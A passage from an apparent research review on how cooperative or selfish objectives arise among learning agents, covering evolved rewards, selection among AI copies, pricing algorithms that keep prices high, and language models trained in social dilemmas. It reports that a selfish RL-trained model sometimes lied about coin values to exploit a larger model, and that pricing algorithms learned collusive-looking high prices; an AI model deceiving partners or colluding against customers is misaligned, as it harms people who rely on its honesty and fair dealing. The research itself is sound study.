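If types are visible, guilty agents cooperate with each other and defect against selfish ones. They earn more than selfish agents whatever their share of the population, so guilt spreads. If types are hidden, guilty agents cannot tell whom to cooperate with, and selfish agents earn 1 more than they do. Selfishness spreads until the share of guilty agents falls to 83%, when they stop cooperating too. Everyone then earns nothing, so selection stops. Most agents still have the unselfish preference, but it no longer affects anyone's behaviour.

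Visibility helps a preference survive only if the preference changes how others respond. An altruistic agent with a fixed weight of 0.4 on the other's payoff cooperates with everyone, so a selfish partner that recognises it will exploit it. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) reports that altruistic preferences can support cooperation in every class of two-strategy game, through reciprocity between agents that know exactly how altruistic their opponents are.

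McAvoy and colleagues' review of this research summarises a more general argument for actions that can vary by degrees. An agent whose preferences differ slightly from its material payoff will act slightly differently from its best reply. This lowers its payoff very little, because payoffs are flat near a best reply. If the partner can see the difference in preferences, however, it may respond in proportion to it. A small concern for others can therefore raise the agent's payoff overall if it is visible, but only lowers it if hidden.

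Imitation is the obvious threat, because a selfish agent gains if it can display the signs of a trustworthy one. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes a signal that is harder to fake. In its model, people can adopt an AI system that restricts their later actions, and a selfish person can copy that choice only by accepting the same restriction.

Unselfish preferences can also survive if similar agents tend to meet, even if other agents cannot observe those preferences. Suppose an agent meets its own type with probability a and a random member of the population otherwise. In the donation game, an agent that always cooperates then earns ab − c more than one that always defects. With b = 2 and c = 1, cooperators spread when a is above one half.

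Fair learning needs neither condition. The selfish partner never finds out the fair learner's objective, and the pairs can form at random. The partner responds only to the fair learner's strategy, which it encounters over many rounds. Repetition therefore partly substitutes for the visible preferences in a one-round game.

Fair learning also has a different effect from the preferences in these economic models. Economists who use such models usually assume that agents reach an equilibrium and study how preferences change it. In all the examples McAvoy and colleagues studied, the outcomes of two fair learners were also equilibria for selfish agents. Fair learning only made the agents more likely to reach the good equilibria.

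### Experiments that evolve the reward

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, also let evolution choose the rewards of neural-network learners. They used the Cleanup and Harvest worlds described earlier, with five agents at a time drawn from a population of 50. Each agent learned from its own apples and fines plus an internal reward, which a small neural network calculated from how much each of the five agents had recently earned. Reinforcement learning trained the agents' behaviour, while selection and mutation slowly changed the weights of the reward network.

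| Who plays together | Who has the reward network | What selection acts on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | Nobody | Own return | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| Random agents | Each agent has its own | Own return | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Agents that are similarly cooperative | Nobody | Own return | No better |
| Agents that are similarly cooperative | Each agent has its own | Own return | Very high |
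| Random agents | All five share one | The group's total return, for the reward network | Very high |

When agents met at random, evolution mostly failed to produce useful social rewards, because an agent that cleaned also fed the selfish agents around it. Grouping similar agents removed this problem, but only if they also had internal rewards. Without internal rewards, an agent still gained nothing by cleaning, so there was probably too little cooperation for grouping to help.

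The experiment's design helps explain why the shared network succeeded. Wang and colleagues gave all five agents the same internal reward and selected that reward by the group's total payoff, so a selfish reward could not exploit an unselfish one within a group. The experiment shows that evolution can find a good social reward without a designer specifying it, but not that such a reward would survive if each agent's own payoff determined which rewards spread.

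The evolved networks also differed between the two worlds. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' earnings rewarding, while Harvest seemed to require a more complicated reward that discouraged overharvesting.

*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) gives agents a reward based on what evolution is supposed to favour among relatives, without running the evolution itself. Each agent values another's reward in proportion to how many genes they share. In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, two agents that share three of four genes would each gain 0.75 × 2 − 1 = 0.5 by cooperating, so cooperation becomes dominant.

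Other simulations replace the designer's measure of fitness with births and deaths. In *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas* (2024), Q-learners reproduce and die while they learn, and a single replacement rate sets the balance between learning and evolution. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, let the rewards evolve as well. Their simulated prey and predators gain energy by eating, lose it by moving, and reproduce when they have enough. Each newborn inherits reward weights for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators, but has to learn its behaviour from scratch with reinforcement learning.

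Over roughly 500 generations, prey often evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which the researchers interpret as fear. An animal cannot learn from its own death, so here an objective other than fitness helps the agent even without a social dilemma. Prey did not evolve a fear of fixed pits that took away 10 units of energy.

In two of the five main runs, however, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators and a strong attraction to other prey. In a third run, the prey split into two lineages, one that stayed in groups and one that turned away from predators more sharply. Both persisted for millions of steps, although the second eventually became more numerous. The same environment can therefore support several objectives, and five runs are too few to say how often each one prevails.

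### Selection among copies of one agent

In the models above, selfish objectives fail because of how agents affect each other. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, describe a way for them to fail even when the agents do not interact. Their model concerns many copies of one AI agent, which they call a lineage. Each copy must choose between completing its task and following a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. The main result depends on three assumptions:

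- The situations, and which action is rewarded in them, are independent from one generation to the next and do not depend on what the copies do.
- In each generation the same action is rewarded for every copy. A copy that took that action leaves m copies, and one that did not leaves none.
- There are so many copies that the share taking each action is exact.

Suppose that the environment rewards the task in a share p of generations and conduct in the rest, and that a share f of the copies chooses the task. The lineage grows by a factor of mf in the first case and m(1 − f) in the second. Growth multiplies over generations, so its long-run rate is the average logarithm of these factors:

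log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

The slope with respect to f is zero when p/f = (1 − p)/(1 − f), so the lineage grows fastest when f = p. If the environment rewards the task 80% of the time, 80% of the copies should choose it. This is probability matching, which looks like a mistake for an individual.

| Share of copies choosing the task | Chance that a copy is rewarded | Growth lost per generation |
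|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.193 |
| 80% | 68% | 0 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.044 |
| 99% | 79.4% | 0.429 |
| 100% | 80% | Infinite |

A copy that maximises its own chance of a reward always chooses the task. If every copy does so, the whole lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct. The growth lost by any other choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the environment's reward frequencies and the lineage's action frequencies,

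p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Small departures from the optimum cause little loss because the loss near the optimum grows with the square of the distance from it. But the losses compound, so after 100 generations a lineage that chooses the task 90% of the time is about 1% as large as the best one.

Matching is best only because all the copies face the same risk. If each copy faced its own independent draw, 80% of those choosing the task would survive every generation, and always choosing it would be optimal. If the copies face the same draw in half of the generations, it is best for 88% of them to choose the task.

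A lineage can learn the right share by counting how many generations rewarded the task. If it starts from a uniform prior and k of n generations rewarded the task, it should choose the task with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). Brennan and colleagues also show that selection can produce the same numbers without any learning. In their example, many lineages have fixed shares, initially spread evenly between 0 and 1. After three generations that reward the task and one that rewards conduct, the population's average share is two thirds, the value the formula gives. This is one of the clearest matches between learning and selection, although the learner estimates frequencies and does not maximise its own reward.

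The difference between these two objectives also appeared in small neural networks trained over 20,000 generations in an environment with 144 situations. A network that predicted which action would be rewarded, and kept training on its whole history, lost 0.0011 in growth per generation. Networks that used a policy gradient method to increase their own rewards moved toward always choosing whichever action was rewarded more often. As a result, they lost more than 1, and the loss was still rising.

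The matching result is a theorem about the model, and there is no evidence yet that selection among real AI agents works this way. The networks show that the choice of training target matters in an environment built to fit the theory. Brennan and colleagues propose an experiment on a language model but have not run it. The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. If copies that take the unrewarded action can still leave some descendants, always choosing one action may be best. With a finite number of copies, a lineage can die out by chance even if it matches the frequencies. And since a copy's reward never depends on what the other copies do, we can't infer from the model whether selfish learners would survive in a game such as hawk-dove.

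## Do the results hold for neural networks and language models?

Most of the learners described so far have strategies that fit into a handful of numbers. Neural networks and language models differ from them in ways that could change the outcome:

- A small learner keeps a separate number for each action and can change one without touching the rest. A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so what it learns in one can alter its behaviour in another.
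- Agents in larger environments usually see only part of what is going on.
- A language model has already learned a great deal about how people behave before it plays its first game.
- Nobody can list all the possible strategies. Even a table that gives one of 15 prices for each of 225 situations allows more than 10²⁶⁴ strategies. Researchers therefore have to work out from the agents' behaviour what they have learned.

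### Scarcity and aggression in a simulated orchard

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied games in which cooperating takes a long series of actions rather than a single choice. In their Gathering game, two agents collect apples worth 1 each. Either can fire a beam, and an agent hit twice leaves the game for a while. Firing earns no direct reward. Each agent sees only nearby squares and learns from the apples it collects, using a neural network that estimates the value of eight possible actions.

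The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long an agent was removed after being hit. After 40 million steps, agents fired often if apples were scarce or removals were long, and much less if apples were plentiful. This fits the simplest prediction of both the selection and optimisation views, that agents learn whatever the payoffs favour. An agent gains nothing by removing the other when apples grow back faster than it can eat them. Earlier training can't explain the result because the networks started from scratch.

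In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. A wolf can catch it alone, but the reward is higher if the other wolf is nearby. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint catch was larger.

Leibo and colleagues then reduced both games to payoff tables. They took policies trained under different conditions, labeled the more aggressive or solitary ones "defect" and the others "cooperate", and recorded the rewards for each pairing. Most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, and so were some versions of Wolfpack. Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack, although a model based on those tables would treat the two games alike.

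Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each strategy is to learn. Aiming a beam at a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting together takes more skill than hunting alone. A replicator equation for the two strategies leaves out this difficulty because it assumes that both are already available. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards also defected more readily, although patience usually helps cooperation in repeated games. In Gathering, this is probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes later.

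Willis and colleagues' more recent mushroom game also showed that payoffs alone do not decide what networks learn.

### Algorithms that learn to charge more

Many firms now let software set their prices, and economists have asked whether learning algorithms would compete or keep prices high together. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that sell similar products, each at a cost of 1 per unit. If the firms set prices only once, the Nash equilibrium price would be about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit, is about 1.93.

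Each firm used a Q-learner that chose among 15 prices and remembered the two prices charged in the previous period. That makes 225 possible states and a table of 3,375 estimates. After charging price a in state s and earning profit π, the learner changed one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the prices a′ available in that state, and δ = 0.95 is the discount factor. In period t the learner picked a price at random with probability exp(−βt), and otherwise chose the price with the highest estimate. In the main experiment α was 0.15 and β was 0.000004, so the learner had a 67% chance of picking at random after 100,000 periods and a 2% chance after a million.

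The algorithms' profits averaged 0.85 on a scale where 0 is the profit at the one-round equilibrium and 1 is the monopoly profit. The average stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 across 10,000 combinations of α and β. The average fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

Economists usually count high prices as collusion only if the firms are also ready to punish a price cut enough to make it unprofitable. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single period. In pairs that had settled at a price of 1.78, the other algorithm responded by cutting its price by about 13%, and prices usually recovered within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first algorithm's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

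The algorithms also priced almost competitively when punishment could not support high prices. Algorithms without memory earned little more than the one-round equilibrium profit. When δ was lowered to 0.35, profits fell to 0.16 on the same scale, and up to 0.12 of that could be due to the coarse price grid.

These results limit how far we can generalise from Wolfe and Plotkin's study, in which nearly all isolated pairs of selfish gradient learners ended up defecting. They fit better with Barfuss and Meylahn's finding that learners that estimate values by trial and error can learn to cooperate when they remember the last round.

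### High prices without any punishment

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, found high prices among algorithms that could not punish a rival. Their two firms sell identical goods at a cost of 2 per unit, and customers buy from the cheaper firm at any price up to 10. The algorithms have no memory of past prices and optimize only current profit, so the equilibrium price is just above cost.

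The outcome depended on which estimates an algorithm updated. Algorithms that updated only the estimate for the price they had just charged, as an ordinary Q-learner does, settled at a median price of about 8.4. Others also calculated what every other price would have earned against the rival's current price, and updated all their estimates. Every run with these settled at 2.13, after about 100 periods.

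For example, suppose both firms charge 8 and share a market of one unit, so each earns 3. A firm that charged 7.90 would win the whole market and earn 5.90. But suppose it last tried 7.90 when its rival was cheaper, sold nothing, and now estimates that price at 2.50. If it updates only its estimate for the price it charges, the estimate for 7.90 stays at 2.50. If it updates its estimates for every price, with a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for 7.90 rises to 2.84 after one period and 3.15 after two. That is more than the 3 it earns by charging 8, so it undercuts.

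In the earlier analysis of Q-learning, updating only the chosen action changed the path of learning but not the rest points, because a softmax learner keeps trying every action. Asker and colleagues' algorithms always take the action with the highest estimate, so a wrong estimate of an unused price's value can last forever and create new rest points.

Banchio and Mantegazza's *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) analyses a related process with two prices. A learner that updates only its estimate for the price it charged learns about the high price mostly when both firms are charging it. Its estimate of the high price therefore stays favourable during a price war, and both firms eventually return to that price. A learner that updates both estimates finds that charging the high price while its rival charges the low one would earn nothing, so it keeps charging the low price.

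Asker and colleagues tried several changes to the learners that update only the chosen price:

- With more firms, high prices became rare. The share of runs that ended above the equilibrium price was 100% with two firms, 72% with three, 20% with four and 0.1% with ten.
- Random experimentation helped only partly. In their most intensive version, an algorithm was still experimenting 40% of the time after 10,000 periods, when the researchers switched experimentation off. The median price then settled at 4.15.
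- Telling the algorithm that customers never buy more at a higher price worked much better. It could then correct some of its estimates for prices it had not charged, and every run ended between 2.03 and 3.84.

The two research groups disagree about how much of this applies to the 2020 result. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call high prices "genuine" collusion if punishment sustains them and "spurious" if the algorithms are missing a chance to earn more. They attribute the spurious kind to the way Asker and colleagues' algorithms explore. Those algorithms start with estimates above any possible profit, so they try each price until the results lower its estimate. When Calvano and colleagues used neutral starting estimates and random exploration in a similar market, algorithms without memory learned to price within one or two steps of cost. Algorithms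 with memory charged high prices only if they gave enough weight to the future.

This is a good reply for algorithms without memory, but it does not settle what happens in algorithms with memory. Asker and colleagues also simulated learners that had memory and valued future profits. When these learners updated every estimate, prices were still above the competitive level, but considerably lower than when they updated only the estimate for the chosen price. They conclude that punishment can explain part of the increase over competitive prices, but that a significant part is unrelated to punishment.

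The timing of price changes also matters. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), Q-learners without memory charged high prices when both firms changed their prices at the same time, but hardly did so when the firms took turns. After a price war, two firms that move together can return to the high price together. A firm that moves alone raises its price while its rival's price is still low, loses its customers, and learns not to try again. This supports the view that the way agents interact can change the outcome even if their rewards stay the same.

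### Collusion or incomplete learning?

The newest evidence challenges the 2020 result on its own ground. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in almost the same market as Calvano and colleagues, then switched learning off and examined the finished strategies. On a scale where 0 is the equilibrium price and 1 the monopoly price, the pairs averaged 0.67. (This scale measures prices, so one can't compare it directly with the profit figure of 0.85.)

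| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one algorithm to undercut for one period | The cut does not pay in 92% of pairs |
| Calculate the best possible reply to the partner's finished strategy | It raises discounted profit by 17.5% on average |
| Force one algorithm to raise its price for one period | The partner cuts its price in 94% of pairs |
| Match algorithms from different training runs | The price index falls from 0.67 to 0.13 |
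| Play against a program that cooperates until undercut, then never again | 77% of algorithms undercut it within four periods |

Some of these tests provide weaker evidence about punishment than they seem to. Calvano and colleagues note in their reply that a strategy punishing any departure from the usual price will also respond to a price rise with a cut. An algorithm that never faced an unforgiving opponent in training had no opportunity to learn how to respond to one.

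The recovery of prices after a forced cut is also poor evidence, on its own, of a learned punishment, because even pairs of randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time. In 89% of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs, all 225 combinations of past prices eventually lead back to the same long-run prices. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 92% of their sessions and took it as evidence that the algorithms had learned to restart cooperation.

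The 17.5% gain is much harder to reconcile with effective punishment. A firm can earn it by planning several periods ahead, based on how its partner will respond to each price. It would miss this gain if it undercut for one period and then returned to its old strategy. Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their sessions reached a Nash equilibrium, that imperfect play caused an average loss of only 0.2%, and that even a clever opponent could barely exploit the trained algorithms. In the newer study, both algorithms were playing a best reply in only one of the 1,024 pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check covered only single departures from the usual prices, which would explain the difference.

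Their training procedure differed somewhat from the original, with a fixed length and periodic restarts. When they trained five pairs by a procedure closer to the original, the average gain from the best reply fell to 10.4% but did not disappear. Five pairs are too few to give a precise figure. The calculation also assumes that the partner has stopped learning and that the firm knows the partner's whole strategy. A real firm would have to discover the profitable reply by experimenting, and its partner might adapt in the meantime.

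On balance, the evidence favours incomplete learning over fully effective collusion, at least for these Q-learners. Their retaliation makes the simplest kind of undercutting unprofitable, but better replies exist that the algorithms never found, so their high prices are usually not an equilibrium. The dispute is still open. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats converged Q-learners as following an implicit code of punishments, citing the 2020 experiment as support.

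For customers, the distinction may matter less than how long the high prices last. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learners' high prices become permanent once experimentation ends. If the algorithms keep experimenting at a constant rate, play never settles permanently. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) argues that the harm then depends on how well high prices withstand the experimentation, much as stochastic stability depends on how many mistakes it takes to leave an equilibrium.

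### Neural networks that set prices

Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners need about a million periods to settle, which is more than a century if a period lasts an hour. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, replaced the Q-learners' value tables with neural networks, one to estimate the value of a price and another to choose the price. The networks can choose any price in a continuous range, and each observation also changes their estimates for similar prices. They could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years if prices change hourly.

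In 36% of cases, the networks' learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In most other cases, a cut would have raised profits by only a few hundredths of a per cent. Sharing parameters across prices therefore made learning much faster without making competition inevitable. But the test covers only one-period cuts, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's Q-learners passed a similar test even though a longer plan would have been profitable. No one has tested whether neural networks learn punishments that would deter such a plan.

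Frick also discusses a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station did. The increase took about two years. This is important evidence that the effect also occurs outside simulations, although researchers usually can't tell from market data whether the algorithms punish price cuts.

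### Selection among prompted language models

A group of language models can change its behaviour without being retrained, because selection can act on the instructions the models follow. Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) gives an example. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource and meets a random partner in every round. One agent, the donor, may give up any amount, and the other receives twice that amount. This is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, except that the agents take turns and can choose how much to give.

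Agents are told to finish with as many units as possible. Donors receive information about the recipient's reputation, so they can refuse to help an agent that has been selfish. After the final round, the top-scoring half of the agents survives, and newcomers receive strategies from the previous generation. The agents play the game twice in each generation, so that every agent is the recipient in one of the two final rounds. Otherwise, selection would favour agents that happened to receive last.

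The outcome depended heavily on the model. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned more on average than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which earned more than groups of GPT-4o agents. Results also differed between runs with the same model.

Without reputations, evolutionary theory predicts that selection on individual scores will eliminate giving, but when donors can reward generous partners, both generous and selfish populations may be stable. The difference between the language models is more informative. They all faced the same payoffs and selection rule, so their earlier training is the most likely explanation. In most evolutionary models, mutation produces new strategies at random, but here a language model writes them and may favour generous ones before selection has any effect. Comparing these runs with runs that pick survivors at random would help separate the effects of training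 and selection.

### Reinforcement learning that changes the model

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves. The policy gradient method rewarded each player for its own payoff. One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the actions renamed A and B so that the models were less likely to recognise it.

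In another game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, and neither knows at first who has the higher value. They exchange messages, then each states how many coins it wants. If the requests add up to more than ten, the players receive coins in proportion to their requests. When both ask for everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If the player who values the coins more gets all ten, each player averages 50 per round, provided the roles even out over time.

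In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's rewards started above the level of mutual defection and gradually fell to it. In Trust-and-Split, the models ended up telling each other honestly how much they valued the coins and then asking for all of them. In a third game, where players divided several kinds of item without talking, models from every family also ended up playing greedily.

This supports the prediction that selfish learners in stable pairs will usually defect. Earlier training can't explain the final behaviour of the models that started out more cooperative, because reinforcement learning overcame their initial tendency to cooperate. But earlier training may explain why they stayed honest, since lying would have gained them little once both players were asking for everything.

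The models' initial cooperation is a poor guide to whether cooperation should last, because in the small games, whether it lasted depended on reciprocity. The researchers did not report how reciprocal the untrained models were, so it is unclear whether a model with stronger reciprocal habits would have kept cooperating.

They then compared three kinds of training for Qwen-2.5-7B. The first rewarded each player for its own payoff, and the second for the sum of both payoffs. The third, Advantage Alignment, is a form of opponent shaping that keeps the player's own payoff as its objective but also uses the partner's rewards during training. The table gives the average reward per round in Trust-and-Split, over eight training runs.

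| First player's training | Second player's training | First player earns | Second player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Own payoff | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of payoffs | Sum of payoffs | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum of payoffs | Own payoff | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own payoff | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Sum of payoffs | 44.9 | 37.1 |

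Rewarding the sum produced almost perfect cooperation, as the reward-design view predicts, but it also left the models open to exploitation by selfish ones, which is the problem separate owners would face. Models trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated less but lost little to selfish partners.

Piche and colleagues also trained selfish models against partners that did not learn. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, the selfish learner's reward rose while its partner's fell. The learner sometimes misstated which player valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted the false claim. Against a model trained with Advantage Alignment, which responded to cooperation with cooperation and to greed with greed, the selfish learner found no way to exploit its partner and learned to cooperate. The analysis of reactive strategies predicts this result for a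 strongly reciprocal partner.

Changing partners improved the outcome of selfish learning in McAvoy and colleagues' simulations, but not in Piche and colleagues' experiments. The latter sometimes matched a model with older versions of itself, and every run without the opponent-shaping term still ended in greedy play. This is not a close test of the earlier result, which relied on a population that included a few strongly reciprocal agents from the start. Older versions of one model may all lack that reciprocity.

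Opponent shaping was not fully reliable either. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play. When the same settings were applied to Olmo 3 7B, a model from another family, all three runs broke down and the model began to produce malformed text. The models trained with Advantage Alignment are also small by the standards of late 2026, and larger models may start with more reciprocal habits. Every game had only two players, so the experiments don't show how a large, varied population of language models would learn.
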